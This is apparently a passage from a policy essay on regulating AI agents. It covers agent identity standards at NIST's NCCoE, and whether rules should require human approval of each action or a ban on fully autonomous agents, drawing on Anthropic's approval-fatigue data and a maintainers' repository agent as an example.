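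A relying party has to establish an agent's identity before it can hold the operator to a declared level. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible US project on agent identity at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to manage actions ranging from human-approved to fully autonomous. Their open questions include how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves an action, and how to make any tampering with logs detectable.

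The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session that described the demonstration project as still planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".) The project is intended to produce a practical guide for organisations, so the result would not impose duties on anyone.

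It may not help the maintainers much either, because Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. To the maintainers, the repository agent is one of those external agents.

Hsu and colleagues report that SR 26-2, the guidance US federal banking regulators issued in April 2026 on the risks of banks' models, excludes generative and agentic AI. They fear that if an agent causes serious harm at a bank before a shared framework exists, regulators will respond with crude rules.

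California's reporting duties for autonomous ride services start at Level 3 of driving automation. A similar threshold for AI agents would give operators a reason to declare a level just below it. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring basic approval records at every level and extra safeguards only at higher ones.

### The dispute over required approval

Anthropic makes the main case against requiring a person to approve every action. It points out that experienced Claude Code users approve less but interrupt more, and concludes that a rule prescribing approval would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argues that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when needed. Anthropic avoids strong recommendations elsewhere in the study, but says it is confident in this one.

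Anthropic's measurements of approval fatigue in its paid testers support this argument. The testers rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, and the repository agent's operator would pass 50 during the second run of the day if he had to approve every tool call. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login requests until he approves one. An approval given out of fatigue is also a poor record of who was responsible.

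This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one against requiring it for a few important actions. On a typical day, the repository agent's six runs might produce 200 tool calls but only six pull requests. Claude Code's users also reject whole plans far more often than permission prompts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce fatigue.

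Required approval also helps when an action is hard to undo. A person monitoring an agent can intervene only if he sees the problem in time, and nobody can recall a sent email or a release that users have already installed. The repository agent runs at midnight and 04:00, when its operator is probably asleep. Waiting for his approval is slower, but it lets him catch a mistake after he wakes up, before the agent acts.

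Anthropic also points out that software, the source of most of its evidence, is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare results before release. In fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, users may be slower to stop approving each step. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they can work with fewer interruptions, although that doesn't make its data wrong.

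A relying party's choice also depends on what it can check. A signed approval leaves a record, but an outsider can hardly tell whether an operator is "in a position to intervene". A rule based on Anthropic's principle would need its own test. For example, a regulator could require that someone be able to stop an agent within ten minutes, then check this by asking for a stop at a random hour. The maintainers could do the same with the repository agent, though an operator with other commitments might reasonably prefer signing six pull requests a day to being on call at all hours.

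Mitchell and colleagues (2025) would go further, arguing, in Anthropic's summary, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. This is convincing when an agent's tools and permissions stay the same, since removing human checks lets more mistakes take effect. It is less convincing as a comparison between agents, because a rule based on autonomy alone would restrict an unsupervised agent that operates a calculator before a supervised one that controls a chemical plant.

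Supporters of a ban could reply that developers rarely give an agent only a calculator, and that useful agents tend to gain tools as well as autonomy. A clear ban would also spare regulators from judging each agent's limits.

But someone would still have to decide which agents are fully autonomous. If the definition required an agent to choose its own goals, the repository agent would be legal even if its operator never looked at it again. If the definition covered any agent that acts without approval, much ordinary automation would become illegal, and some operators would keep an approval step but approve requests without reading them. Regulators who relied on declarations to enforce the ban would face the maintainers' original problem, because an operator could appear to comply by ticking "operator-directed".
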